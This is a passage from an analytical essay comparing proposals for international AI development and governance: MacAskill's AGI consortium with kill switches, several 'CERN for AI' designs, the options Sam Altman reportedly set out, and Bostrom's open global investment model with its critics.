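Britain found after 1946 that it could not rely on an American promise once Congress had passed a law against sharing nuclear secrets. The kill switches are meant to give smaller founders a stronger guarantee than a promise. MacAskill does not explain whether one founder could use them alone. If one could, a single government could shut down models that hospitals and banks everywhere relied on, by mistake or as blackmail. If several had to agree, the United States might finish copying the weights before they agreed.

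American soldiers and engineers could also reach a switch inside an American data centre and cut its connection to the outside. A better design might let the chips run only while new authorisations kept arriving from abroad, so that cutting the connection would stop them. This mechanism would have to be hard to remove, even for someone with physical access to the chips. If the weights had already been taken out of the data centre, the government could run them on American companies' chips, which no founder's switch would control.

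MacAskill acknowledges that the United States might reject the idea, and describes a milder version from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the project's chips and can destroy only its own. The other eight could then destroy at most half of the computing capacity. If compute needs keep falling tenfold every two years, halving the supply would set the project back by about seven months. That delay would hurt, but a government close to superintelligence might accept it.

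The divided key has a similar limit. It protects stored weights, but a model has to be unlocked before it can answer questions or continue training, and the operator could then copy the weights unless the hardware kept them hidden. The United States might also object that six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights without it. Its veto in the voting would not extend to the key unless the designers made the American share compulsory.

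The promise to renegotiate would be even harder to rely on. Under MacAskill's plan, the members would replace the treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, but he does not explain what happens if they miss the deadline. Both sides in the satellite talks expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe could wait. AGI might widen the American lead, as Forethought acknowledges, and the American government would then not need to offer better terms. If the interim rules stayed in force meanwhile, as Intelsat's did, the American government could keep its 52 per cent.

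### What China would be asked to accept

MacAskill would invite China to buy equity. Excluding it would take a major decision, for which the United States would need the support of at least five other founders. The invitation would not be very attractive. China would have to stop its own frontier training unless a body under American control allowed it, and it would have to let that body check what its companies were doing. It would also have to trust the members not to use superintelligence against it. If it refused, the members would cut it off from AI trade and perhaps from advanced chips, many of which it already cannot buy.

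Soviet delegates complained in 1964 that America had chosen a measure that gave it a majority. Almost the same complaint would apply to the AGI plan, and China has more ways to act on it than the Soviet Union did. Moonshot, DeepSeek and others are months behind the American frontier, and 29 countries have signed the agreement for China's own AI organisation. The offer of equity and cheap access might keep some of those countries in good standing, and could draw them away from China.

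Intelsat could serve its customers while the Soviet Union ran a separate network. But if an AGI project paused as planned while China kept training, the project's lead would shrink every month. Cutting off AI trade with China would reduce Chinese developers' income, but people around the world could keep using models such as Kimi K3, whose weights they have already downloaded.

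## Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Most plans for several governments to build AI together are named after CERN, which gives physicists a shared machine, steady funding and colleagues from dozens of countries. University AI researchers lack all three. *CERN for AI*, an overview of such plans on the blog machinocene, opens by quoting the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2017 that he looked at his peers in physics "with envy". Since then, people have used "CERN for AI" to describe institutions that have very little in common.

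### One name, several institutions

The least ambitious version would give scientists shared computers. A biologist can rarely afford thousands of AI chips, so a public body would buy them and let universities use them. The European Commission supports something like this, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called in 2024 for a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. CERN's own AI project with Mistral is also a tool for scientists. It is at an early stage, and according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, the partners have published no budget or timeline.

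Others have proposed an international laboratory for AI safety. Ho and colleagues suggested one in 2023, modelled on CERN and ITER. It would give leading researchers large amounts of compute and access to AI companies' most advanced models. It would not build frontier models itself, so the companies would have to agree to provide that access.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants a European competitor to the American AI companies. The Public AI Network's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) uses a comparison that fits a competitor better, since CERN sells nothing and has no commercial rivals. Airbus began in 1970 as a consortium of French and German manufacturers that wanted to compete with American aircraft makers. It succeeded slowly, delivering its first aircraft to an airline in 1974 and not passing Boeing in annual deliveries until 2003.

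The most drastic version would merge the leading AI companies into one project for the whole world. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has sketched how this might work, and Sam Altman has named a similar idea after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

### Four designs

*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, sets out the Centre for Future Generations' plan to spend €30 billion to €35 billion over three years on a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. The laboratory would run three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect, such as systems with mathematically provable limits on their behaviour, rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods. It would also train large models, partly to earn money and partly for practice.

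*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the laboratory's first members be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Representatives of the member countries would have ultimate control. Two independent expert boards would publicly review whether the work still served the laboratory's mission and how the laboratory scaled up and deployed its models.

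The plan has little in common with CERN. Its research structure comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives programme directors unusual freedom to choose what to fund. It would legally be a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that governments can create by regulation, without the long wait for countries to ratify a treaty. But an EU body depends on the EU's budget, which governments renegotiate every seven years, while CERN's members can't reopen their commitments as easily.

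*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sets out a plan for a wider group of countries. It calls them "bridge powers", meaning countries with substantial AI talent and computing power but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. It argues that such a country must either depend on American or Chinese models, which their owners could restrict or withdraw, or avoid them and fall behind economically and militarily.

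CERN's founders were in a similar position, but the US government welcomed their laboratory. An AI partnership would compete with some of America's most valuable companies and buy its chips from another. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the project would have to use American-designed processors, so the United States could slow it through export controls.

The blueprint leaves the budget and voting rules to the founders. It suggests that members might contribute chips, data or staff as well as money, and lists ITER among its precedents. ITER's troubles with in-kind contributions are a reason for caution, though chips would cause fewer problems than ITER's magnets because one working chip can replace another.

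In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes a single civilian project that starts with a few companies and countries and keeps growing. The partners would first develop chips and data centres that even the most capable intelligence agencies could not steal from. Then they would work together on safety, testing each other's models and agreeing on conditions for going further. They would pool their compute and algorithms to build AI well beyond human ability only after these steps. Finally, they would share it with the world, often in weaker versions.

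The order matters because merging the companies' secrets before securing them would let a thief steal them all at once. Brundage also considers dividing the secrets internally so that no single person could leak them all. But he doesn't want the project itself to be secret, so while the model weights would stay secured, outsiders could see who had access to what, study the models under controlled conditions and hear from protected whistleblowers.

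The most far-reaching proposal is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other development of it. Companies could still make narrower systems. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately leave aside whether governments would accept such a ban and what laws would enforce it.

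| | Centre for Future Generations | Oxford blueprint | Brundage | Multinational AGI Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | European countries and close partners | Bridge powers, without the United States or China | A growing group of companies and countries | Countries that agree to ban all rival projects |
| Budget | €30–35 billion over three years | Tens of billions for infrastructure; no fixed sum | No fixed sum | Contributions from member states |
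| Governance | Member governments, with two expert boards | Governments oversee managers who can act quickly | Wide approval for risky decisions, perhaps by randomly chosen people | Member states together |
| Secrecy | Open research, with a guarded tier for sensitive work | Members share findings; release of models undecided | Secret weights, but a public project | Highly secure and exclusive |
| Purpose | Trustworthy AI and a European industry | Independence from American and Chinese models | Safe superintelligence that benefits everyone | Preventing a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI development |

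The European and Oxford plans would each add a developer to the field, so they can start without anyone else's consent. Brundage's project would work only if today's leading developers joined it, and the consortium would have to stop those developers from building advanced AI themselves.

The proposals also differ on security. On a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, Juijn and colleagues would start by protecting model weights at level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Brundage wants level 5, which might stop the best-equipped states. If the European laboratory reached the frontier, a foreign intelligence agency could probably steal its model unless members had paid for better protection by then.

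Brundage wants power over the merged project spread as widely as possible. Governments and the public would have a say in the rules the AI follows and in how much risk to accept. He points out that a country with a secret AI project could use its votes to slow the joint one, a problem CERN's voting rules never had to address. Choosing some decision-makers by lot might help, because they would have no project to protect.

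He doesn't settle what to do about military uses or how to divide the commercial rights, which are two of the hardest questions. Companies might join to avoid stricter regulation or nationalisation, but their shareholders would want to know what they were getting in exchange.

A more basic problem is that the consortium needs nearly every capable country to obey the ban. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) suggests one way to enforce a similar arrangement. An international agency would monitor computing, and only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import large numbers of chips. In return, they would get frontier models from a shared laboratory. Restricting imports would work well against countries that have to import their chips, but it would be less effective against China, which increasingly makes its own and is the most important country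 to include after the United States.

### Hassabis's plan and Altman's three options

In early 2025, Hassabis called for three international bodies, one of them a "CERN for AI". This research collaboration would work on the last steps to AGI. A separate agency like the IAEA would watch for unsafe projects, and many countries would decide how to use the systems through a body like a technical United Nations.

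Altman presented his own version to OpenAI's staff in the week of 13 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026). All public information about the meeting comes from people who spoke to The Information, which published its report on 19 October.

His first option was an international agency modelled on the IAEA, which would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor compute use worldwide. OpenAI's leaders had proposed something similar in 2023, and Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* reports that Altman seemed to favour it. His second option, which he called the "Demis plan", would merge the leading laboratories or bring their work under one organisation. The News International adds that this organisation would supply frontier models to the participating countries.

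The third option was the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. One developer would build AI that improves itself, become overwhelmingly rich and powerful, and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that its rivals need. Altman called this outcome terrible and said he had included it only for completeness. (The label is a little unfair. Yudkowsky has used destroying the world's GPUs as an example of how drastic an act might be needed to stop dangerous AI, and he opposes the race that Altman was describing.)

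Altman presented inspection and a merger as alternatives, whereas Hassabis wanted both. A merged laboratory would need inspectors anyway. OpenAI would give up much less under inspection alone than in a merger, since it would stay independent.

OpenAI reportedly plans to decide within a year which option to promote. According to The Information's sources, Altman also complained that few existing proposals for a speed limit on AI were workable. Infobae treats the standards authority that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up as a small version of the Demis plan. That seems wrong, because the authority would set rules and accredit auditors while the three companies kept building competing models.

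### What €10 billion a year buys

The Centre for Future Generations' proposed budget for a "CERN for AI" totals €31.5 billion. Chips account for €13 billion, buildings and cooling for €6.5 billion, and the links between chips for €5 billion. Another €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 people, including those who could otherwise work for private AI companies, an average of €500,000 a year. Energy and other running costs make up the rest.

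That comes to €10.5 billion a year, or roughly $12 billion. Anthropic has about $70 billion of purchases and leases due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, nearly six times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap in research, because part of Anthropic's compute serves customers. But the laboratory would also need compute to serve users if its models were good, and Anthropic is only one of several competitors.

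The comparison is similar for electricity, with the laboratory's computers needing 470 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate programme aiming for 10 gigawatts, about twenty-one times as much. Juijn and colleagues chose the figure of 200,000 Nvidia "superchips", each containing two AI chips, so that the laboratory could compete with the leading companies by 2026. That target was reasonable in 2024, but a European project starting now would need a higher one to compete.

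Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about what medium-sized countries can afford. They project that in 2028 the leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion to build and the most expensive training run about $7 billion. On those figures, the roughly €25 billion the European plan sets aside for chips, links and buildings would pay for one leading cluster. But they also note that Dario Amodei expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, several times their own estimate for that year. If Forethought's trillion-dollar estimate for the end of the decade is closer to the truth, no partnership without the United States or China could spend enough to keep up.

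Raising even the smaller sum would be difficult. Juijn and colleagues think it unrealistic to take the money from the existing EU budget. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has about €95 billion over seven years to support everything from medicine to farming. They suggest that governments could borrow jointly, as they did on a far larger scale during the pandemic, or attract private investors. But investors would want a return and might press the laboratory to release models early.

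### Spending less and choosing better

Supporters respond to the spending gap by arguing that a partnership should not copy the companies. Petropoulos and colleagues point to DeepSeek, which came close to matching the best American models with far less money. Juijn and colleagues argue that companies mostly imitate each other, so a laboratory that tries neglected methods might find something they have missed. The partnership could also focus on reliability, which hospitals and public services may value more than small gains on benchmarks.

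Specialising makes sense for safety research, where a small team can have a useful idea. It is less convincing as a way to make Europe independent of American AI companies. If the laboratory discovered a better way to train trustworthy models and published it, American companies could use the method on much larger computers and make most of the money, as they did with the web. The world would be safer, but Europe would still be buying American models. If the laboratory kept the method secret, it might gain a commercial lead and leave everyone else's models less safe.

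A partnership could attract talent more easily than it could secure compute. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers either work outside the United States and China or originally came from elsewhere. They think many could be persuaded to return home. But the figure includes people who left decades ago, and citations measure influence rather than skill at managing a huge training run. Still, a partnership would need only a small fraction of them, and some researchers would prefer to work for democratic governments.

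The case for pooling data is more modest. Most of the text used to train frontier models is already public, but members could share the cost of cleaning it and paying experts to label it. They also hold records that companies cannot easily get. French and British computing centres have been testing federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and sends out only the changes to the model. Two health services could use this method to improve the same model without showing each other their patients' files.

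The cheapest option is to start from an open model. Juijn and colleagues accept that if open models reach the frontier, building everything from scratch would waste money, and they would then shift more of the laboratory's resources to improving and adapting those models. Abecassis and colleagues object that open models lag behind, by about three months according to one passage and more than six according to another. They also warn that licences can forbid military use and that governments may stop companies from publishing dangerous models, which would leave a country that relies on open models with only those it had already downloaded.

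Kimi K3, which Moonshot published after both papers appeared, makes starting from an open model more attractive, since Moonshot can't take back the copies. But a European defence ministry might not want to build on a model trained under Chinese rules, and Beijing could forbid the next release. So an open model can save a partnership the cost of its first training run, but the partnership would still need people and computers to continue alone if new releases stopped. Those would probably cost less than the full European plan, because the members could keep a smaller team's skills current and expand the team only when necessary.

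### What Europe and others have built

Governments have made more progress on computers than on a common project. In 2024, the EU's shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips, many of them old, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for the equivalent of 1.8 million. Jupiter, a supercomputer in Germany, has since added about 24,000. The EU also plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each, which Abecassis and colleagues expected to be ready by 2027. If all five opened, they would have about half as many chips as Anthropic arranged to use in a single deal with Google, although the chips are of different kinds.

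The gigafactories would solve only part of the problem, because companies and researchers could rent time on them for many separate purposes and nothing would require the members to train one model together. Juijn and colleagues warn against spreading chips across every participating country and would allow at most five sites, because chips in a large training run must constantly exchange information and distance slows the exchange. Governments that pay for a computer usually want it at home, so this limit would be one of the first rules they challenged.

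The Commission responded to von der Leyen's promise with RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which brings together funding, computers and data for scientists who use AI. A pilot began in November 2025 with €107 million, about a third of 1 per cent of the budget the Centre for Future Generations proposed for a CERN for AI. The centre's *Raise the bar submission* argues that RAISE could grow into the research hub of a real CERN for AI if the Commission designed it properly.

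International teams have also released models. The best known is BLOOM, which more than a thousand volunteers from dozens of countries developed with the company Hugging Face, using a French public supercomputer. It was released in July 2022, about fourteen months after the project began. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3, and worked in 46 human languages. Its makers showed that a large international group could train a model of that size quickly, but BLOOM performed well below OpenAI's best in a comparison by Stanford researchers later that year.

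Universities and companies in several European countries developed EuroLLM with EU support. It covers all 24 official EU languages. Its 2024 version had 9 billion parameters and did well against other European models of its size. Kimi K3 is about three hundred times larger. Another group, ALT-EDIC, had less than €100 million to share among 16 countries that want models in their own languages. Juijn and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect competitive systems from this, since large multilingual models have repeatedly beaten smaller ones built for a single language.

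These models are useful to people whose languages American companies support poorly, and they keep some expertise in Europe. None of them would protect a government much if it lost access to a frontier model, because none can do the same work.

### Too little, or one too many?

Some supporters of a European laboratory think the Commission is using the name "CERN for AI" but has abandoned the idea behind it. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* calls for a pan-European research centre and says that current initiatives fall far short of one. A centre would bring people together in one place, while a programme that funds scattered groups would not. But those groups can start work now, and a large centre with the wrong director or a poor research plan would be an expensive mistake.

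Pataki and Reddel warn in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that catching up will cost more each year the EU waits. That is probably true of catching up with the frontier, where spending keeps rising, but reaching any fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year as algorithms and chips improve. The case for hurrying therefore depends on whether Europe needs the best model in the world or one that is good enough for uses such as running its hospitals.

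A successful partnership would also add a competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, when two equally matched teams are completely hostile to each other and know nothing about anyone's capability, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. That increase overstates the danger of a European project, because a team far behind the leaders would put little pressure on them. But the members want to be near the frontier for the sake of their independence, and the closer they got, the more pressure they would put on the leaders.

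Abecassis and colleagues expect the opposite effect, because a responsible project might attract the best researchers and so force companies to behave better. It could also give its members more influence in negotiations over AI rules. Both effects are possible, but neither is automatic. After spending tens of billions of euros, governments might be less willing to accept limits on the kind of model they had paid for. The partnership would be safer if members agreed in advance which test results would stop its training, and let outsiders check those results.

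A merger avoids adding a competitor, but governments could spend years arguing over ownership and voting while companies kept training models. People who consider the danger urgent may therefore prefer inspection and limits, which leave the existing companies in place. Inspection is not a quick solution either, since the IAEA took forty years to acquire its present powers.

The first step in Brundage's plan is to develop chips that resist tampering and can report their location, along with data centres that outsiders can inspect without being able to steal the models inside. A merged project would need these to protect its weights, and inspectors would need them to check whether a country was keeping its commitments. Governments could start funding this research before they agreed on who should build advanced AI, or whether anyone should.

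## Bostrom's proposal: companies that the whole world can own

A national project, a CERN for AI and an Intelsat for AGI would each require governments to build something new. In a July 2025 working paper, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, proposes that private companies develop AGI and that people and governments everywhere be able to own part of them. He calls this "open global investment" and describes it as "basically the status quo", although today's companies match it only partly. He says he is not strongly convinced that the idea is right, and mainly wants people to be able to compare it with more radical plans.

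### AGI Corp

Bostrom's main example is a hypothetical American company called AGI Corp, which trades on a stock exchange. Private investors, pension funds and governments around the world buy its shares. Even rivals such as China may buy them, with a cap of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit all of humanity would also hold a significant stake.

All shares would earn profits, but different classes could carry, for example, 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy one-vote shares, while the other classes might go only to founders or to citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI. If a company had 999 one-vote shares and one 1,000-vote share, the owner of the 1,000-vote share would get a thousandth of the profit but could outvote everyone else combined. Bostrom would prefer both money and votes to be widely distributed.

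The company's board would meet more often than most boards and have more resources for internal oversight. The American government could still block an unsafe product, halt work on more advanced models or insist on vetting staff. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Either the company or the government could therefore stop a dangerous model, whereas in a government project only the government could.

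Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one such company or several. Having several would be closer to today's industry, but a single company with a big lead could pause more easily. Governments could create that lead by subsidising the company, restricting its rivals' access to chips and letting it buy those rivals out.

### Making seizure expensive

Any government would be tempted to seize a company that built AGI. The company might be enormously profitable and militarily important, but have relatively few employees to defend it politically. Arms manufacturers protect themselves partly by spreading factories across politically important districts, which an AI company could not do as easily.

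Bostrom suggests borrowing a tactic from oil and mining companies that operate in unstable countries. AGI Corp could put some of its intellectual property in overseas holding companies and keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad. If the American government seized everything on its own territory, it still wouldn't have the whole business.

He also suggests an electronic safeguard. Several countries would regularly send coded messages to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to stop sending them to shut the data centres down. Like MacAskill's kill switches, this would fail if the government had already copied the weights.

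These protections could also make the company less safe. Keeping weights in several countries gives thieves more places to attack, so Bostrom would spread data centres only as far as security allows. A data centre abroad might keep running after the US government ordered a halt for safety reasons.

### Why rely on property law?

Bostrom gives three reasons for his model. Courts and investors already know how property rights work, whereas a new international body would be untested. With wide ownership, powerful people in many countries would stand to lose money if a government broke the rules. The plan could also start immediately, because it is close to what companies do now.

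The legal argument is that American law protects property more strongly than treaties. If Congress passes a law that contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts follow the newer law. But the Constitution gives owners, including foreign shareholders, the right to sue for compensation if their property is seized. Congress cannot remove that right with an ordinary law.

Bostrom admits there have been exceptions. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that the government could cancel promises to pay debts in gold. Wartime and emergency laws have also allowed the government to freeze or seize foreigners' assets. The second exception is more serious for his plan, because the foreign investors he most wants to reassure come from rival countries.

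His best-known example of a broken treaty also shows the limits of property law. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, then seized the land in 1876–77 after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed compensation, which came to about $100 million. The Sioux have refused it because they want the land back, and the unclaimed money has grown to about $2 billion. A foreign government that bought AGI shares to have a say could likewise win money in court eventually, but only after other people had decided what to use the AI for.

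### Is a stock market more inclusive than a government?

Bostrom points out that an American government project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of humanity who live outside the United States, even though it sounds more representative than a company. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything.

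Calculating the Gini coefficient starts with ranking everyone in the world from the smallest stake to the largest. A graph then shows what share of the total the first 10 per cent of people hold, the first 20 per cent, and so on. If all stakes are equal, the graph is a straight diagonal line. Otherwise it curves below the diagonal, and the coefficient is twice the area between the two.

Suppose every American has an equal stake in a national project and nobody else has any. The graph stays at zero for the first 95.8 per cent of the world's people, then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, or 0.021. The area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the Gini coefficient is 2 × (0.5 − 0.021) = 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

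Bostrom estimates a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. He starts from a published figure of 0.89 for all wealth and raises it because shares are more concentrated. In the United States, the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of listed shares but only about 35 per cent of wealth. The coefficient would be the same if 8 to 10 per cent of humanity held equal stakes and everyone else held nothing. By this measure, the stock market is about twice as inclusive as an American national project, though both leave out most of the world.

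That advantage could easily disappear. If the American government divided a tenth of its project's proceeds equally among everyone on Earth and kept the rest for Americans, the coefficient would fall to about 0.86, well below Bostrom's estimate for shares. Sharing about 5 per cent this way would be enough to match his estimate. Bostrom could fairly doubt that a government would do this. He also argues that taxes on a private company's profits would pay for public services, and that competition between several companies would pass some of the gains on to customers. But he accepts that most of the tax would go to the country where the company is based.

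The measure also works less well for votes than for money. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Even if people around the world held the remaining votes in the same proportions as they hold other shares, the coefficient for votes would be 0.95 to 0.96, about the same as for the national project. Actual influence would be more unequal than that, because the other shareholders cannot outvote the founders when the founders vote together. But Bostrom is right that it is optimistic to assume every American would have equal influence. Voters had no influence over the Manhattan Project because they did not know it existed.

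### What poor countries would gain

Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model, but asks which realistic alternative would give them more. Their governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf.

However, buying shares is very different from receiving them free, as countries outside the project would under MacAskill's plan. Anthropic's price already reflects the profits that investors expect, so a Kenyan pension fund that bought shares today would do unusually well only if the company beat those expectations. The better argument for buying shares is that they could work as insurance, since they would probably pay most if AI became extremely profitable, which might also be when many people were losing their jobs to it. But the countries that most need this insurance have the least money to spend on shares.

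Bostrom also considers whether wide ownership would matter if AI made its owners extremely rich. He calculates that if one investor ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 per cent, every living person could have about ten solar systems. He argues that ownership would still matter because such wealth may never arrive, people also care about their position relative to others, and nervous governments would find shares more reassuring than a stranger's future generosity. The last reason is the most practical, since governments have to decide whether to race to build AI before anyone knows how generous the winner will be.

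### How Bostrom compares the alternatives

Bostrom tentatively prefers his model to projects based on the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat, but he does not rank those three against each other.

| Alternative | Where he thinks his model is better | What he grants the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Companies would resist it less; more countries would benefit; less public money and less concentration of power | It could develop AI very quickly |
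| CERN | Faster to set up; rests on established law; easier to keep secrets | It might be fairer to the world, and great powers might accept it more readily than a national project |
| Intelsat | Individuals and companies can invest; no need for a treaty or large state contributions | It might seem more legitimate, spare foreign members American tax and be easier for China to join |

He also notes that none of these models, including his own, would by itself stop anyone else from building AGI.

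Bostrom's argument about speed has good support, since ITER's members took twenty-one years to get from a summit to a signed agreement. But only the version with several competing companies could start immediately. To create a single company that could safely pause, the government would have to suppress or merge the others, and their owners might resist that almost as strongly as nationalisation.

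*Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique* (Algon, 2025) extends the comparison, mixing Bostrom's views with Algon's own. Algon estimates that Bostrom's model would take months to set up and the government projects would take years, but rates the government projects slightly higher on enforcing safety standards. Algon also thinks a single AGI company would concentrate little power. This seems too optimistic, because such a company might have official backing and no serious competitor.

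### What critics say

Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, objects that the model would reward people for making the world more dangerous. He turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he did not want to contribute to the risk of human extinction. The company is now worth about 2,000 times as much, although later share issues will have diluted the first investors' stakes. Bostrom replied that governments should not retroactively confiscate the gains of people who followed the existing rules. His model would allow higher taxes on the very richest people, such as an extra 10 per cent on incomes above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100 per cent.

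Others think the plan does too little about AI that escapes human control. Bostrom said that every governance model has this problem. A member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed, arguing that an international halt would prevent anyone from building such an AI. The institute wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that his model is the wrong choice for anyone who wants to stop AGI completely. He thinks people are more likely to succeed in making AI safe than in shutting it down.

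Another critic worries that the arrangement could become permanent. Bostrom intends his model to last only until superintelligence arrives, when people may need very different institutions. By then AGI Corp might be the most valuable company in history, and its owners would have the money and the motive to prevent reform.

One commenter said that Donald Trump had made American guarantees worthless, so foreign governments would never rely on them. Bostrom answered that foreigners still bought American assets and that yields on 30-year government bonds were not especially high by historical standards. This is good evidence that investors expect the United States to pay its debts, but weaker evidence that a rival government would trust Washington with a technology that could decide a war.

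### How the model looks in 2026

When Bostrom wrote his paper, most people could invest in leading AI developers only through large listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta. Since then, Anthropic has listed and OpenAI has filed to list, although Forrester's *OpenAI's Proposed IPO Opens a Trifecta of Opportunities For Them* noted that OpenAI had not committed to a date. Fudan University's *The IPO Race Among Three AI Giants* (2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI, and SpaceX and xAI as moving from venture capital towards public markets. In opening ownership to public investors, the industry has moved closer to Bostrom's model.

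Foreign shareholders have gained much less control, since Anthropic's founders can still outvote them. Buying a fifth of the company, Bostrom's suggested limit for one country, would cost about $400 billion at the price after its first trades. The US committee that reviews foreign investment can also block large purchases or restrict the buyer's votes, and Bostrom says investors from countries with strained relations with Washington might need special permission. China has its own barriers, as Meta found with Manus. Cross-ownership might calm the race, but these barriers make it weakest between the United States and China, which need it most.

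Nobody has seized the shares of a leading American AI company. Investors put record sums into Anthropic even after the Pentagon had banned its products and export restrictions had taken Fable 5 offline, so they evidently did not expect their shares to be seized. But the export restrictions cut off a model without affecting share ownership, so a foreign government could own a fifth of Anthropic and still lose access to Claude overnight. If its shares fell as a result, it would be unlikely to win compensation, because American courts seldom award it when a regulation only makes a business less valuable. Bostrom expects the host country to restrict exports of powerful AI, and accepts that rivals might therefore keep their own projects even if they owned shares.

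Government shareholdings can fit Bostrom's model, since he wants governments to invest. The 5 per cent stake that OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government would fit if both sides agreed freely, but it is hard to tell how freely a company has agreed when the buyer can ban its products. Salivio (2026), in *Forrester warns OpenAI IPO & US stake cloud outlook*, reports that Forrester's analysts thought such a stake could change how money flows into frontier AI and how governments regulate it. Bostrom regards a golden share as a possible form of soft nationalisation, which would move a company away from his model. Sanders's plan to take half the stock would break the promise against confiscation outright.

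Wide ownership may also protect companies from rules they ought to face. The stakes that gave pension funds and foreign governments a reason to oppose a seizure would also give them a reason to oppose a long pause. A large stake would give Washington the same reason. Owners do not always put the share price first, as when Amazon reportedly warned about Fable 5 despite its huge stake in Anthropic. But Amazon also sells cloud services to many other companies, and a pension fund that owned only the shares would have less reason to speak up.
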